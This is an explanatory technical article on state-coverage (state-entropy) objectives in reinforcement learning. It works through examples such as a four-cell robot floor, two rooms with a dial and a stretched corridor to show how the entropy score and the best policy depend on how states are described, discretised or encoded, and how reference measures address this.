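# How state-coverage objectives depend on the way states are represented

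## What does a state-coverage objective maximise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. A state-coverage objective sets no task and scores the agent only on how widely it spreads its visits over the situations it can get into. The usual measure of spread is entropy, a quantity from information theory. Computing it requires a list of the situations, which the designer has to draw up because the environment does not come with one. The behaviour that scores best with one list can be mediocre with another.

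### States, policies and visits

Suppose a small robot moves around a floor of four cells, A, B, C and D, laid out in a two-by-two square. At each time step it waits, moves one cell clockwise, or moves one cell anticlockwise. Its state is a description of its situation that, together with its next action, determines the probabilities of what happens next, called the transition probabilities. On this floor, the name of the cell is enough to specify the state. A clockwise move from A leads to B with probability 1, though on a slippery floor the robot might reach B with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. An observation is what the robot's sensors deliver, and it can contain less information than the state. If cells A and C have identical walls, a camera image doesn't show which of the two the robot is in.

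A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy, the cycler, always moves clockwise. Another, the lingerer, also moves clockwise from B, C and D, but in A it waits six times out of seven. On each lap, the lingerer therefore spends an average of seven steps in A and one step in each other cell. Over a long run, the cycler spends 25% of its time in every cell, while the lingerer spends 70% in A and 10% in each of the others. The state-visitation distribution of a policy π, written d_π, gives these long-run shares of time.

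Shannon entropy turns the shares into a single number:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

The sum is over all states s, and base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. For the cycler, each of the four cells contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. For the lingerer, cell A contributes 0.7 × 0.515 and each other cell 0.1 × 3.322, for a total of about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally visited cells that would have the same entropy. For the lingerer, this is about 2.6. With N states, the entropy is at most log₂ N, which it reaches only when all N states are visited equally often.

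State entropy is different from the entropy of *actions*, which the better-known "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" adds to the ordinary reward. The cycler never randomises an action, yet it has the highest possible state entropy. High action entropy doesn't guarantee high state entropy either. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that the dynamics of a constrained or poorly controllable body can turn very varied actions into highly correlated paths through the states.

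### The objective and the reasons for it

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, gave the objective its standard form: among all policies, find one whose state-visitation distribution has the highest entropy, or max_π H(d_π). They compute the shares with a discount, a factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s)

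Here P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t. With γ = 0.99, the weights decay over roughly a hundred steps. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) argue that an exploring agent should also visit states beyond any such horizon. They instead use undiscounted long-run shares, like those in the four-cell example.

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues works in rounds. Each round estimates how often the current mixture of policies visits each state, assigns every state a temporary reward, which is higher for states visited less often, and trains a new policy to collect that reward. The new policy is added to the mixture with a small weight, and the next round starts from the updated mixture. Hazan and colleagues prove that the entropy of the mixture's state visits comes within any chosen margin of the maximum, provided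 that the estimates and the training in each round are accurate enough.

To follow the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps to it. The objective averages visits over many runs, so no single run has to cover much. On the four-cell floor, an agent that picks a cell at random, walks there and waits forever gets the same 2 bits in the long-run average as the cycler. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state environment where one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy there, in the worst case over the possible environments, picks a random state, reaches it by a route that reveals nothing, and stays in it. It therefore achieves maximal coverage without learning that fact.

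The main reason to pursue a state-coverage objective is that the task is often specified later or keeps changing. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers tend to revise a reward by trial and error, and that collecting fresh data for every revision is wasteful. In their approach, the agent first explores without a reward, then uses only the stored data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward it is given. For this to succeed, the data must include every state that some policy can reach with more than a negligible probability. Compared with learning for one reward known in advance, this increases the number of trial runs by a factor of about the number of states. Jin and colleagues do not maximise entropy, but they show that an exact maximiser would give similar coverage.

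The other motive is pretraining, by analogy with language models, which learn from raw text before anyone adapts them to a task. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) gives a worst-case argument for it, taken from earlier work by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues. Suppose that adapting to a task is harder the greater the relative entropy of the required visits from the pretrained ones. If the task is to stay in D, that relative entropy is the logarithm of one over D's share of the pretrained visits, which is 2 bits for the cycler and 3.3 bits for the lingerer. An opponent who chose the task after seeing the pretrained policy would pick a neglected state, so the safest pretrained policy neglects none. The argument holds under its assumptions, but real tasks do not come from opponents, and the argument covers only the states on the designer's list.

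SEMDICE (December 2025) learns a single entropy-maximising policy from whatever past data is available. On twelve simulated robot tasks, it adapted faster than earlier state-entropy methods but slower than CIC, which learns a repertoire of distinguishable skills. EVE (March 2026) finds the policy from the eigenvectors of a transition matrix, without trial runs, and spreads visits over state-action pairs. Adamczyk and colleagues, who developed EVE, have tested it only in deterministic gridworlds with known transitions. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, of 24 task-free objectives, in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They found that curiosity methods, which reward prediction error or a model's uncertainty, were the strongest family overall. Entropy methods gave mixed results. Two that differ in how they learn and sample the features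 that define novelty had mean gains of −1.7% and +25.8% across the same nine settings.

### Why coverage looks like a measure of options

An agent's options, in the sense meant here, are the different outcomes it could bring about. Having more options raises the maximum entropy, log₂ N, because an agent that can reach more states can spread its visits over more of them. When the robot is locked out of C and D, no policy can score more than 1 bit, and opening the door raises the maximum to 2 bits.

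*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) explicitly measures an agent's choice by the states it can reach. In the paper, a helper agent assists another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals, by widening the leader's choice. The paper defines "discrete choice" as the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps, and "entropic choice" as the entropy of the leader's state after that many steps. Entropic choice is never larger than the logarithm of discrete choice. When the researchers computed both for a leader moving at random on a small grid, open areas scored high and a dead end scored lowest, which matches intuition. That agreement is nearly automatic on a grid, because a random walker drifts into whatever cells are open and every cell counts once.

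*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a similar case in which an agent controls a fence around its pet. When the objective gave the entropy of states, including the pet's location, the same weight as the entropy of the agent's actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. When the objective gave state entropy no weight, the fence was open about half the time. The paper describes this result as the agent giving its pet more freedom, measured by the pet's state entropy.

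The inequality holds in only one direction. The lingerer can reach all four cells but still scores 1.36 bits, so a low entropy may reflect the agent's policy rather than a limit on which states it can reach. The *maximum* entropy over policies is a better guide to what is reachable, but even that can fall short of log₂ N, because the dynamics of many environments make it impossible to visit all states equally often. A separate test is needed to determine whether more coverage means more options when the states are not cells on a grid.

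### Three choices behind the number

H(d_π) has a value only once we have chosen which situations count as distinct, how much weight each region gets, and, for continuous states, how to measure distance. In the four-cell example, all these choices were implicit in the drawing of the floor.

The score depends on which states the description treats as distinct. A robot that stands still and waves its arm stays in one state if the description is its floor position, but passes through hundreds if the description is its joint angles. With camera images, a flickering lamp can produce new states while nothing moves. Such decisions can reverse the ranking of two robots even when neither changes its behaviour. Suppose cell A is a large room, both robots spread their time there evenly across it, and the designer divides it into seven cells but leaves B, C and D whole. The lingerer now spends exactly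 10% of its time in each of ten cells and scores 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten cells, while the cycler scores 2.70.

Published experiments contain the same kind of decision. For MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, Hazan and colleagues cut position and velocity into a 10 × 9 grid, which caps the entropy at about 6.5 bits. Lee and colleagues scored MountainCar on a 51 × 51 grid, where the cap is 11.3. For a simulated four-legged "Ant" with 29 state variables, Hazan and colleagues kept the two floor coordinates and squeezed the other variables into five random combinations. Agents built on language models need a rule too. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, treat two situations as the same when the text the agent receives matches exactly. That works in a simulated household whose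 messages come from fixed templates, and they concede that free-form text would need something subtler. (They also penalise repeats instead of maximising entropy outright, for fear that the agent would wander off into varied but irrelevant behaviour.)

Weighting states is a separate decision from dividing them into cells, although in a finite world it can have the same effect. If states are weighted by floor area, a big empty hall outweighs a cramped workshop. By joint angles, neither room has any weight, and a set of postures is weighted by the degrees it spans. By camera image, a place is weighted by how many different pictures it yields. Maximising entropy over N states is the same as minimising the relative entropy between the visits and a uniform target, which equals log₂ N − H(d). The uniform target is one choice among many, and Hazan and colleagues allow any target distribution Q in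 its place. If Q is 70% for A and 10% for each other cell, the lingerer matches it exactly and gets a perfect score again, this time with only four cells.

Measuring coverage in continuous space requires a notion of distance, because a robot practically never returns to exactly the same point, so counting repeat visits fails. How crowded a region is must be estimated from how close together the visits lie, either by dividing the space into cells or by measuring the distance from each visit to its nearest neighbours. These distances depend on how states are represented. Two spots on either side of a thin partition may be ten centimetres apart on the floor plan, involve identical joint angles, and give camera images with hardly a pixel in common. Units matter too, because differential entropy, the continuous version of entropy, changes with the coordinates. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous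 Action Spaces* (2026) had to rescale each environment's observations by one common mean and standard deviation before comparing the state entropy of several methods.

In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) start from a different measure of spread, the probability that two visits drawn at random fall in the same state. This is 0.25 for the cycler and 0.52 for the lingerer, and lower is better. They then replace "the same state" with a graded similarity computed from the output of an encoder, a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a list of numbers called its embedding. They train the encoder on the agent's own experience, so they don't have to specify a distance by hand, as an earlier method, MEPOL, required. They acknowledge that the agent then spreads its visits evenly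 over the encoder's representations, not over the raw observations.

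## Why does the entropy change when the same states are described differently?

Visits that are even under one description of the states are usually uneven under another, so an agent trained to spread its visits evenly will learn different behaviour depending on the description. When the states form a finite list, this happens if a designer splits or merges entries. When they are continuous, a change of scale is enough, even if it keeps all the information.

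### Renaming, splitting and merging

Shannon entropy depends only on the share of time spent in each state, not on the states' labels. Swapping the names of cells A and C leaves the same four numbers in the sum. More generally, as Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro recall, applying a function f to the states never raises the entropy. It leaves the entropy unchanged only if f is one-to-one, meaning that no two states get the same new label.

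A worked solution from Stanford's *EE276* (2026), a course in information theory, proves this by computing one quantity in two ways. Let S be the state and f(S) its label. The pair of them has entropy H(S), because anyone who knows the state also knows the label. But the entropy of the pair is also the entropy of the label plus the average entropy that remains in the state once the label is known, written H(S | f(S)). Therefore

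H(S) = H(f(S)) + H(S | f(S))

The last term is an average of entropies, so it cannot be negative. Merging states removes exactly this term. Splitting one state into several pieces adds the entropy of the visits among the pieces, multiplied by the share of time spent in the original state.

Splitting a state changes the entropy because of a requirement Claude Shannon used to derive the formula. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he required that breaking a choice into two successive choices leave the total unchanged. For example, H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) must equal H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3). The factor is ½ because the second choice comes up only half the time. He also required entropy to vary smoothly with the probabilities and, when all outcomes are equally likely, to grow with their number. Only −K Σ p log p, with K a positive constant, meets all these requirements.

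### Two rooms and a dial

Suppose a robot can divide its time as it likes between two rooms. One is empty. The other has a dial that jumps at every step to one of eight equally likely positions. Nothing else in the environment depends on the dial, and the robot can read it only from inside that room. Let p be the share of time the robot spends in the room with the dial.

If the designer's list of states leaves out the dial, there are two states and the entropy is H(p, 1 − p), which peaks at 1 bit when p = 1/2. If the list includes the dial's reading, there are nine states: the empty room, and the dial room with each of the eight readings. By the splitting rule, the entropy is now H(p, 1 − p) + 3p, because eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits and the robot is in the dial room with probability p. The entropy is highest when the robot visits all nine states equally often,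 so p = 8/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

| Time in the dial room | Entropy, dial ignored | Entropy, dial recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 bits | 2.50 bits |
| 8/9 | 0.50 bits | 3.17 bits |

Each policy wins under one description and loses under the other. The rooms and the robot's abilities are the same in both columns.

The same calculation gives a rule for any number of groups of states. Let qᵢ be the share of time in group i, and Hᵢ the entropy of the visits inside that group. The total is

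H = Σ qᵢ (Hᵢ − log₂ qᵢ)

Now move a tiny amount of time from group i to group j. Per unit of time moved, the total changes by (Hⱼ − log₂ qⱼ) − (Hᵢ − log₂ qᵢ). At the maximum no such move can help, so Hᵢ − log₂ qᵢ must have the same value for every group. Call that value L. Then qᵢ = 2^Hᵢ / 2^L, and because the shares add up to 1,

qᵢ = 2^Hᵢ / Σⱼ 2^Hⱼ

Each group's best share of time is proportional to 2 to the power of its internal entropy in bits. That number is how many equally visited states would produce the same entropy, so a group gets time in proportion to the number of states it effectively contains. The empty room counts as 1 state and the dial room as 8. The large room that the designer earlier cut into seven cells counts as 7, and the three undivided rooms count as 1 each, so the best policy there spent 70% of its time in the large room.

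The distortion grows exponentially with the amount of irrelevant detail. If the dial is replaced by ten lamps that flicker on and off independently, the room counts as 1,024 states, and the best policy spends 99.9% of its time there. The effect is smaller when the dial's positions are not equally likely. A dial with eight positions but only 2 bits of entropy counts as 4 states, so the best policy spends 4/5 of its time in that room.

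The detail has this effect only if it is unevenly distributed. If a second display showed the dial in the empty room as well, both rooms would gain 3 bits, the total would become H(p, 1 − p) + 3, and the best share would return to 1/2. Randomness isn't essential. A dial that the robot turns by hand would raise the maximum just as much, but the robot would have to turn it to reach the new states, whereas a random dial (or sensor noise that is stronger in one place than another) produces new states even if the robot does nothing.

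Text-based agents face the same issue when the same situation can be worded in several ways. Dupty and colleagues prove that an observation the agent hasn't yet met in an episode always raises the entropy of its observations so far. If the program compared text letter by letter, five descriptions of the same simulated kitchen would therefore each count as a gain in coverage. Dupty and colleagues note that exact matching can fail to recognise a near-duplicate but will never penalise a new observation. That guarantee applies to observations, not states, so two different states that produce the same text still count as one.

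Their method also benefits from merging observations. They assume that every impossible action produces the same error message, wherever the agent tries it. After the first failure in an episode, all later failures therefore count as repeats, and the agent learns to avoid impossible actions in general. If the messages instead named the object that wouldn't open, the agent could get a new observation from each locked cupboard.

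### Entropy on a continuous scale

On a continuous scale there are no separate states to count. The probability of being at exactly one point is zero, so minus its logarithm is infinite. Differential entropy replaces the probability by a density p(x), the probability per unit of length at x:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

If visits are spread evenly over an interval of width w, the density is 1/w and the differential entropy is log₂ w. A width of 8 gives 3 bits, a width of 1 gives 0, and a width of 1/2 gives −1. The negative value has no special significance, because zero bits means as much spread as an even distribution over one unit of length, which depends on the unit chosen. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that differential entropy, unlike discrete entropy, isn't a meaningful amount of information by itself.

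To see what a new coordinate does, let y = g(x), where g is invertible, so that x can be recovered from y. The map turns a short piece of length dx into a piece of length |g′(x)| dx, where g′ is the derivative of g. The piece still contains the same visits, so their density falls by the factor |g′(x)|:

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the visits gives h(Y) = h(X) + E[log₂ |g′(X)|], where E stands for the average. With several coordinates, the local stretching factor is the one by which the map multiplies small volumes. This is |det J|, the absolute determinant of the matrix J of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. The general formula is

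h(Y) = h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|]

Shannon's last term has a minus sign because he differentiates the old coordinates with respect to the new. He interpreted the formula to mean that continuous entropy measures randomness "relative to an assumed standard", a coordinate system in which equal small volumes have equal weight. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) notes that if this standard is made an explicit reference measure that changes along with the coordinates, the entropy relative to it stays the same under any invertible map.

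### When the change is harmless

A linear map, such as a change of units or a rotation, scales the volume of every region by the same factor. Its matrix J is constant, so the last term in the formula is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking. Going from metres to millimetres adds log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, to the entropy for each coordinate that is a length, while a rotation leaves the entropy unchanged.

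The comparison in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* relies on this. Its common rescaling is a linear map followed by a constant shift, so every method's true entropy moved by the same amount. Standardising each method by its *own* spread would have been a mistake. One policy that evenly covers one metre and another that evenly covers ten would have come out equal, since each would have ended up with a standard deviation of 1. (Estimates from a finite sample can still shift somewhat under a common rescaling, because stretching one axis more than another changes which visits are neighbours.)

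With some of the rewards that agents train on, a change of units can alter which policy scores higher. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) rewards each visit with log(d + 1), where d is the distance between its embedding and that of its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier visits. Adding 1 keeps the reward finite when two visits coincide, but it also makes the ranking of policies depend on units. Suppose one policy keeps every visit at distance 1 from this neighbour, while another has half its visits at distance 0.1 and half at 2.5. With base-2 logarithms, the first policy averages 1.00 and the second 0.97. If all the distances are divided by 100, as when switching from centimetres to metres, the first averages 0.014 and the second 0.019. For small distances, log(d + 1) is nearly proportional to d, so the reward favours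 a large average distance over an even spread. An encoder whose outputs are all small numbers would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

### A stretch that reverses the ranking

When the stretching factor varies from place to place, the ranking of policies can change even if entropy is computed exactly. Let x be a position between 0 and 1 on a corridor. Policy 1 spreads its visits evenly over the whole corridor and has an entropy of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Policy 2 spreads them evenly over the right half only and has an entropy of log₂ ½ = −1 bit. Policy 1 covers twice as much of the corridor and scores 1 bit higher.

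A second coordinate, y, equals x on the left half but grows eight times as fast on the right half, so it runs from 0 to 4.5. The map from x to y is invertible, so y identifies every position as precisely as x does. The logarithm of the stretching factor is log₂ 1 = 0 on the left half and log₂ 8 = 3 on the right half.

- Policy 1 spends half its time on each side, so it gains an average of 1.5 bits and now scores 1.5.
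- Policy 2 spends all its time on the right, so it gains the full 3 bits and now scores 2.

Policy 2, which never enters the left half, now has the higher entropy. A fourfold stretch would have produced a tie at 1 bit, and any larger factor favours policy 2. The best policy in y scores 2.17 bits, more than either of these, by spreading its visits evenly over the whole range of 4.5. As in the dial example, it spends 8/9 of its time in the right half, because the right half is eight times as big as the left when measured in y.

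The difference between two policies' entropies can also change with the coordinate system. Shannon does say that the differences on which his theory of communication depends are the same in every coordinate system, but those are differences such as h(X) − h(X | Z), the amount by which learning a signal Z reduces the uncertainty about X. Both terms concern the same overall distribution of X, so a change of coordinates adds the same average stretch to each, and it cancels. Two policies visit different places, so their average stretches differ, as the 1.5 and 3 bits above illustrate, and don't cancel.

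The same problem arises without a sharp bend like the one in the middle of the corridor. MIT's *Lecture 15* works through a smooth case in which x is evenly spread between 0 and 2, and y = x³. We can read x as the side of a cube that a machine cuts and y as the cube's volume. Half the cubes have sides shorter than 1, and their volumes all fall in the lowest eighth of the range from 0 to 8. The side lengths therefore have 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for their range, while the volumes have 1.70 bits, well below their maximum of 3. A machine that maximised the entropy of volume would cut only one cube in eight with a side shorter than 1. There is no mathematical reason to prefer side or volume, and the same freedom of choice lies behind Bertrand's paradox in probability theory.

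A change of coordinate can make almost any policy optimal. If a policy visits every part of the corridor at least a little, we can define y as the share of its visits that lie to the left of x. This y runs from 0 to 1 and rises faster where the policy visits more often, so equal intervals of y contain equal numbers of visits. The policy therefore gets the highest possible score in this coordinate, however uneven its visits were in x. The construction also works in several dimensions, one variable at a time.

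Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021) found this flattening with a neural network in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*. They object that earlier theory of state-entropy maximisation holds only for discrete states and ignores how close continuous states are to one another. Their version of entropy therefore uses a similarity function, which assigns each pair of states a number between 0 and 1, and they tried to learn this function by maximising the entropy objective itself. They tested this on a fixed distribution with two peaks on a line. With a hand-set similarity that decayed with distance, the method recovered the two peaks closely. With a similarity from a learned embedding, it reported a flat distribution, because the embedding had stretched the crowded regions and squeezed the empty ones. The learned similarity worked well when the same data were divided into discrete cells, as one would expect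 if relabelling a finite list cannot raise its entropy.

An encoder trained to increase the coverage score can do so even if the agent stays where it is. Guo and colleagues concluded that maximising the objective alone cannot produce a usable similarity function, except in the simplest cases. They added a separate requirement that consecutive states have nearby embeddings.

### Cutting the scale into cells

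A designer who distrusts densities can cut the continuous space into cells and go back to Shannon entropy. The choice of coordinate comes back with the cells. If a cell around x has a small width Δ, its probability is about p(x)Δ. Minus the logarithm of this is −log₂ p(x) − log₂ Δ, and averaging over visits gives

H ≈ h − log₂ Δ

With d coordinates, the last term becomes d log₂ Δ, so each halving of the width adds about 1 bit per coordinate. According to MIT's *Lecture 15*, we can therefore compare the entropies of two continuous variables only when both are discretized to the same precision. In MountainCar, switching from the 10 × 9 grid to the 51 × 51 grid adds nearly 5 bits to the entropy score of a policy whose visits are smoothly spread, though the car moves exactly as before.

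Whether cells are equally precise also depends on the coordinate used to measure them. If we divide the corridor into eight equal cells of x, policy 1 has an entropy of 3 bits, and policy 2, which uses four of the cells, has 2 bits. If we instead divide it into nine cells of width 1/2 in y, the first covers the left half of the corridor, and each of the others covers one sixteenth of the corridor. Policy 1 then spends half its time in the large cell and a sixteenth in each small one, for an entropy of 2.5 bits. Policy 2 spends an eighth of its time in each small cell, for 3 bits. Like the two rooms, these nine cells consist of one undivided state next to a group of eight. In general, equal cells of width Δ in y have width Δ/|g′(x)| in x, so a region that the coordinate stretches contains more cells and counts for more in the entropy.

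Smaller cells don't resolve the disagreement. As the cells shrink, every policy's entropy grows without limit, while the gap between two policies approaches the difference in their differential entropies. Policy 1 stays 1 bit ahead on finer and finer grids of x, and policy 2 stays half a bit ahead on similarly fine grids of y. Reporting the score as a percentage of the maximum is even more misleading. On a grid of x, policy 2 reaches 67% of the maximum with 8 cells, 90% with 1,024 and 95% with about a million, though it still never enters the left half.

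With limited data, very small cells also make the measurement useless. The entropy counted from n recorded visits cannot exceed log₂ n, and every policy scores log₂ n when each visit falls in a different cell. This limit matters even with the moderate number of bins in the Ant experiment of Hazan and colleagues. They divided each floor coordinate into 16 bins and each of the five random combinations into 15, which makes about 194 million cells and a maximum entropy of 27.5 bits. They estimated the visit shares from ten runs of 10,000 steps, and the counted entropy of 100,000 visits cannot exceed 16.6 bits.

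Estimating entropy from distances to nearest neighbours avoids the need for a grid, but it still requires a lot of data when there are many dimensions. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the error of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of sampled runs and D the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^D times as many runs, which is 4 times as many with two dimensions, 128 times with the Ant's seven reduced variables, and more than 500 million times with its original 29. The same paper notes that researchers usually reduce D by computing entropy over a few chosen features or a learned representation, so the need for data favours descriptions that leave out part of the state.

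### Encoders merge and stretch at once

An encoder with a short output will normally merge many different states, giving them the same or nearly the same embedding. The variety within each merged group, H(S | f(S)) in the earlier formula, then drops out of the objective. Even so, several methods measure coverage only after encoding. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) first learns a map from states to an abstract representation and then maximises entropy there, while Seo and colleagues use an encoder with fixed random weights. Under their reward, a visit whose embedding coincides with those of its k nearest neighbours has d = 0 and earns log 1 = 0, however different the underlying states are.

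In the two-room example, how the robot divides its time depends on which differences between states the encoder keeps. An encoder that drops the dial reading restores the even split between the rooms. One that outputs only the reading, or a blank when there is no dial, still has nine possible outputs, so the robot still spends 8/9 of its time in the dial room. If both rooms are painted the same colour, an encoder that outputs only the wall colour gives every policy a score of zero, and training doesn't favour visiting both rooms over staying in the empty one.

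Merging states in a finite list can never raise the entropy, but an encoder with continuous embeddings can raise it while losing information, by discarding one coordinate and magnifying another. Suppose a robot's visits evenly fill a square room one metre on each side, so that its position in metres has a differential entropy of 0 bits. An encoder that ignores the north–south position and reports the east–west position in millimetres gives about 10 bits, even though its output contains less information about where the robot is. Entropies computed in different embeddings are therefore not comparable, and a higher entropy is not evidence of a better encoder.

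Whether merging states does harm depends on the agent's later tasks. The example stipulated that the dial was irrelevant. If the dial were instead the combination lock on a door, an agent that had seen all eight positions would be better prepared than one that had divided its time evenly between the rooms, and the encoder that ignored the dial would have removed the only difference that mattered. The visit shares are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from the entropy whether the dial matters.

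## Can a coverage objective be made independent of the description?

Some measures of spread keep the same value under every invertible change of coordinates. They compare the distribution of the agent's visits with a second distribution that changes along with the coordinates, so the effect of the change cancels. If the designer picks the second distribution, that choice takes the place of the choice of coordinates. If the second distribution comes from the agent's own behaviour, the designer has nothing to choose, but the measure no longer reflects how far apart the states are.

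### Entropy relative to a reference

A reference measure m fixes how much each region of the state space counts, for example by floor area or by degrees of joint angle. The relative entropy of the visits p from the reference, or KL divergence, is

D(p ‖ m) = ∫ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / m(x)] dx

When m is a probability distribution, D is zero if the visits follow m exactly and positive otherwise, so a coverage objective can maximise −D. Changing to a coordinate y = g(x) divides both p and m by |g′(x)|, so their ratio at each point stays the same, and so does D.

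In the corridor example, policy 1 is spread over the whole length and policy 2 over the right half only. If the reference is uniform in x, policy 1 matches it and scores 0 bits, while policy 2 has twice the reference's density wherever it goes and scores −1 bit. The coordinate y stretches the right half eightfold, so the reference's density there becomes 1/8 and policy 2's becomes 1/4. Policy 2 still has twice the reference's density and policy 1 still matches it, so the scores remain 0 and −1, although the differential entropies in y are 1.5 and 2 bits.

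A designer who had started from y would probably have picked a reference that is uniform in y, which puts only 1/9 of its weight on the left half of the corridor.

| Score (−D), in bits | Reference even in x | Reference even in y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, whole corridor | 0 | −0.67 |
| Policy 2, right half | −1 | −0.17 |

Each column has the same values whether we calculate in x or in y, but the better policy differs between the two columns. Differential entropy is the special case in which m equals 1 in whatever coordinate the designer is using, so specifying m only makes explicit the standard that Shannon had said was assumed.

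Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, explained where such a reference comes from. He objected that Shannon's continuous formula "is not the result of any derivation". Shannon's theorem covers only lists of separate outcomes, so Jaynes started from a list and let it grow denser. Suppose n points fill the corridor, and as n grows, the share of them in any stretch approaches the integral of m over that stretch. Near x, neighbouring points are 1/(n m(x)) apart, so each accounts for a share p(x)/(n m(x)) of the visits. Averaging minus the logarithm of this share gives

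H ≈ log₂ n − ∫ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / m(x)] dx

The first term is the same for every policy, and dropping it leaves −D(p ‖ m), where m is the limiting density of discrete points. With 900 points spaced evenly in x, policy 1 has an entropy of 9.81 bits and policy 2 has 8.81 bits. With 900 points spaced evenly in y, 100 lie in the left half and 800 in the right, so policy 1 has an entropy of 9.14 bits and policy 2 has 9.64 bits. Subtracting log₂ 900 (9.81 bits) from each entropy gives the four numbers in the table.

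Jaynes admitted that when no obvious limiting process produces the space, the formula does not determine the reference measure m, and that the conclusions depend on the choice of m. If all we know is the range of x, the distribution with the highest entropy relative to m is m itself. An agent that maximizes this entropy and can spread its visits freely will therefore reproduce m.

His way out was to look for transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and to require that m keep its form under them. If nothing in a problem singles out an absolute scale of size, for instance, m must be proportional to 1/x. This rule gives the same answer for the side of a cube and for its volume. A machine that cuts cubes with sides between ½ and 2 would cut as many below 1 as above 1, whichever of the two its designer records. That settles the dispute between side and volume, but only for someone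 who already accepts that absolute size is irrelevant, and a customer whose cubes must fit a particular box would not. Jaynes also notes that too small a set of transformations leaves m partly undetermined. On a level floor, one place may be as good as another, but no similar argument makes a bent elbow equivalent to a straight one. (Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller later proved limits on what any rule of this kind can achieve.)

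### Letting the designer name the target

In reinforcement learning, the reference usually appears as a target that the designer writes down. Hazan and colleagues allowed for one, and Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, built their method around it. Their agent minimises the relative entropy of its visits from a target p*, which is the same as maximising

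E[log p*(s)] + H(d_π)

The target is supposed to encode beliefs about the tasks the agent may get later. A roboticist might give little weight to dangerous states, whatever the task. Without such beliefs, the objective reduces to state entropy.

Two of their experiments show how much judgement goes into choosing a target. For a simulated Fetch robot, a gripper arm with a block on a table, they made the target even over the positions of the joints and the block, then reduced the weight of states in which the block had fallen off the table. They also favoured small actions and keeping the arm close to the block. For D'Claw, a three-fingered hand above a knob, they made the target even over the knob's angle, from −180° to 180°. After training in simulation, the real hand turned the knob further in both directions than one trained with soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards varied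 actions. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to match a sensible target on real hardware, but it doesn't show whether the target is neutral. A target even over the finger joints could have given a high score to a hand that moved its fingers without touching the knob.

In the objective of Lee and colleagues, log p* acts as an ordinary reward, and in their comparisons they took it directly from the environment's reward. The stretching term that a change of coordinates adds to the entropy can also be read as a reward. An agent that maximises entropy in y has the same best policy as one that maximises entropy in x and also earns 3 points for every step it spends in the right half of the corridor, and the second agent is clearly not task-free.

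The result also depends on the direction of the comparison between d_π and Q. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative objective that averages log 1/d_π(s) over states drawn from the target Q, whereas relative entropy averages over the states the agent visits. They suggest that with a uniform Q, this objective may favour even coverage more strongly, and it does so on the corridor. Policy 2 never enters the left half, so its loss is infinite under either designer's reference, while policy 1's loss is finite. Both designers would therefore reject policy 2. The loss still changes with the coordinates, but by the same amount for every policy, because the average is over Q. However, the designers agree only about policies that neglect a region completely. The best policy is still the one that matches Q, so one designer wants half the visits in the left half of the corridor and the other wants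 a ninth.

### A theorem about invariant rewards

In *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, Nedergaard and Morales (2026) argue that an intrinsic reward should depend on the agent's information about the environment but not on how that information is represented. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience instead of receiving it for a task. They prove that the only intrinsic rewards that meet this requirement are strictly concave functions of the reciprocal of the occupancy (their term for the state-visitation distribution). The graph of a strictly concave function bends downward everywhere, like that of the logarithm or the square root.

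The proof assumes that the reward for a state depends only on the value of some probability density p at that state, which excludes any reward that uses distances between states. The proof also requires the reward to stay the same when the policy and the environment carry p forward by one step. Only the occupancy meets this requirement, because it is the only distribution that such a step leaves unchanged.

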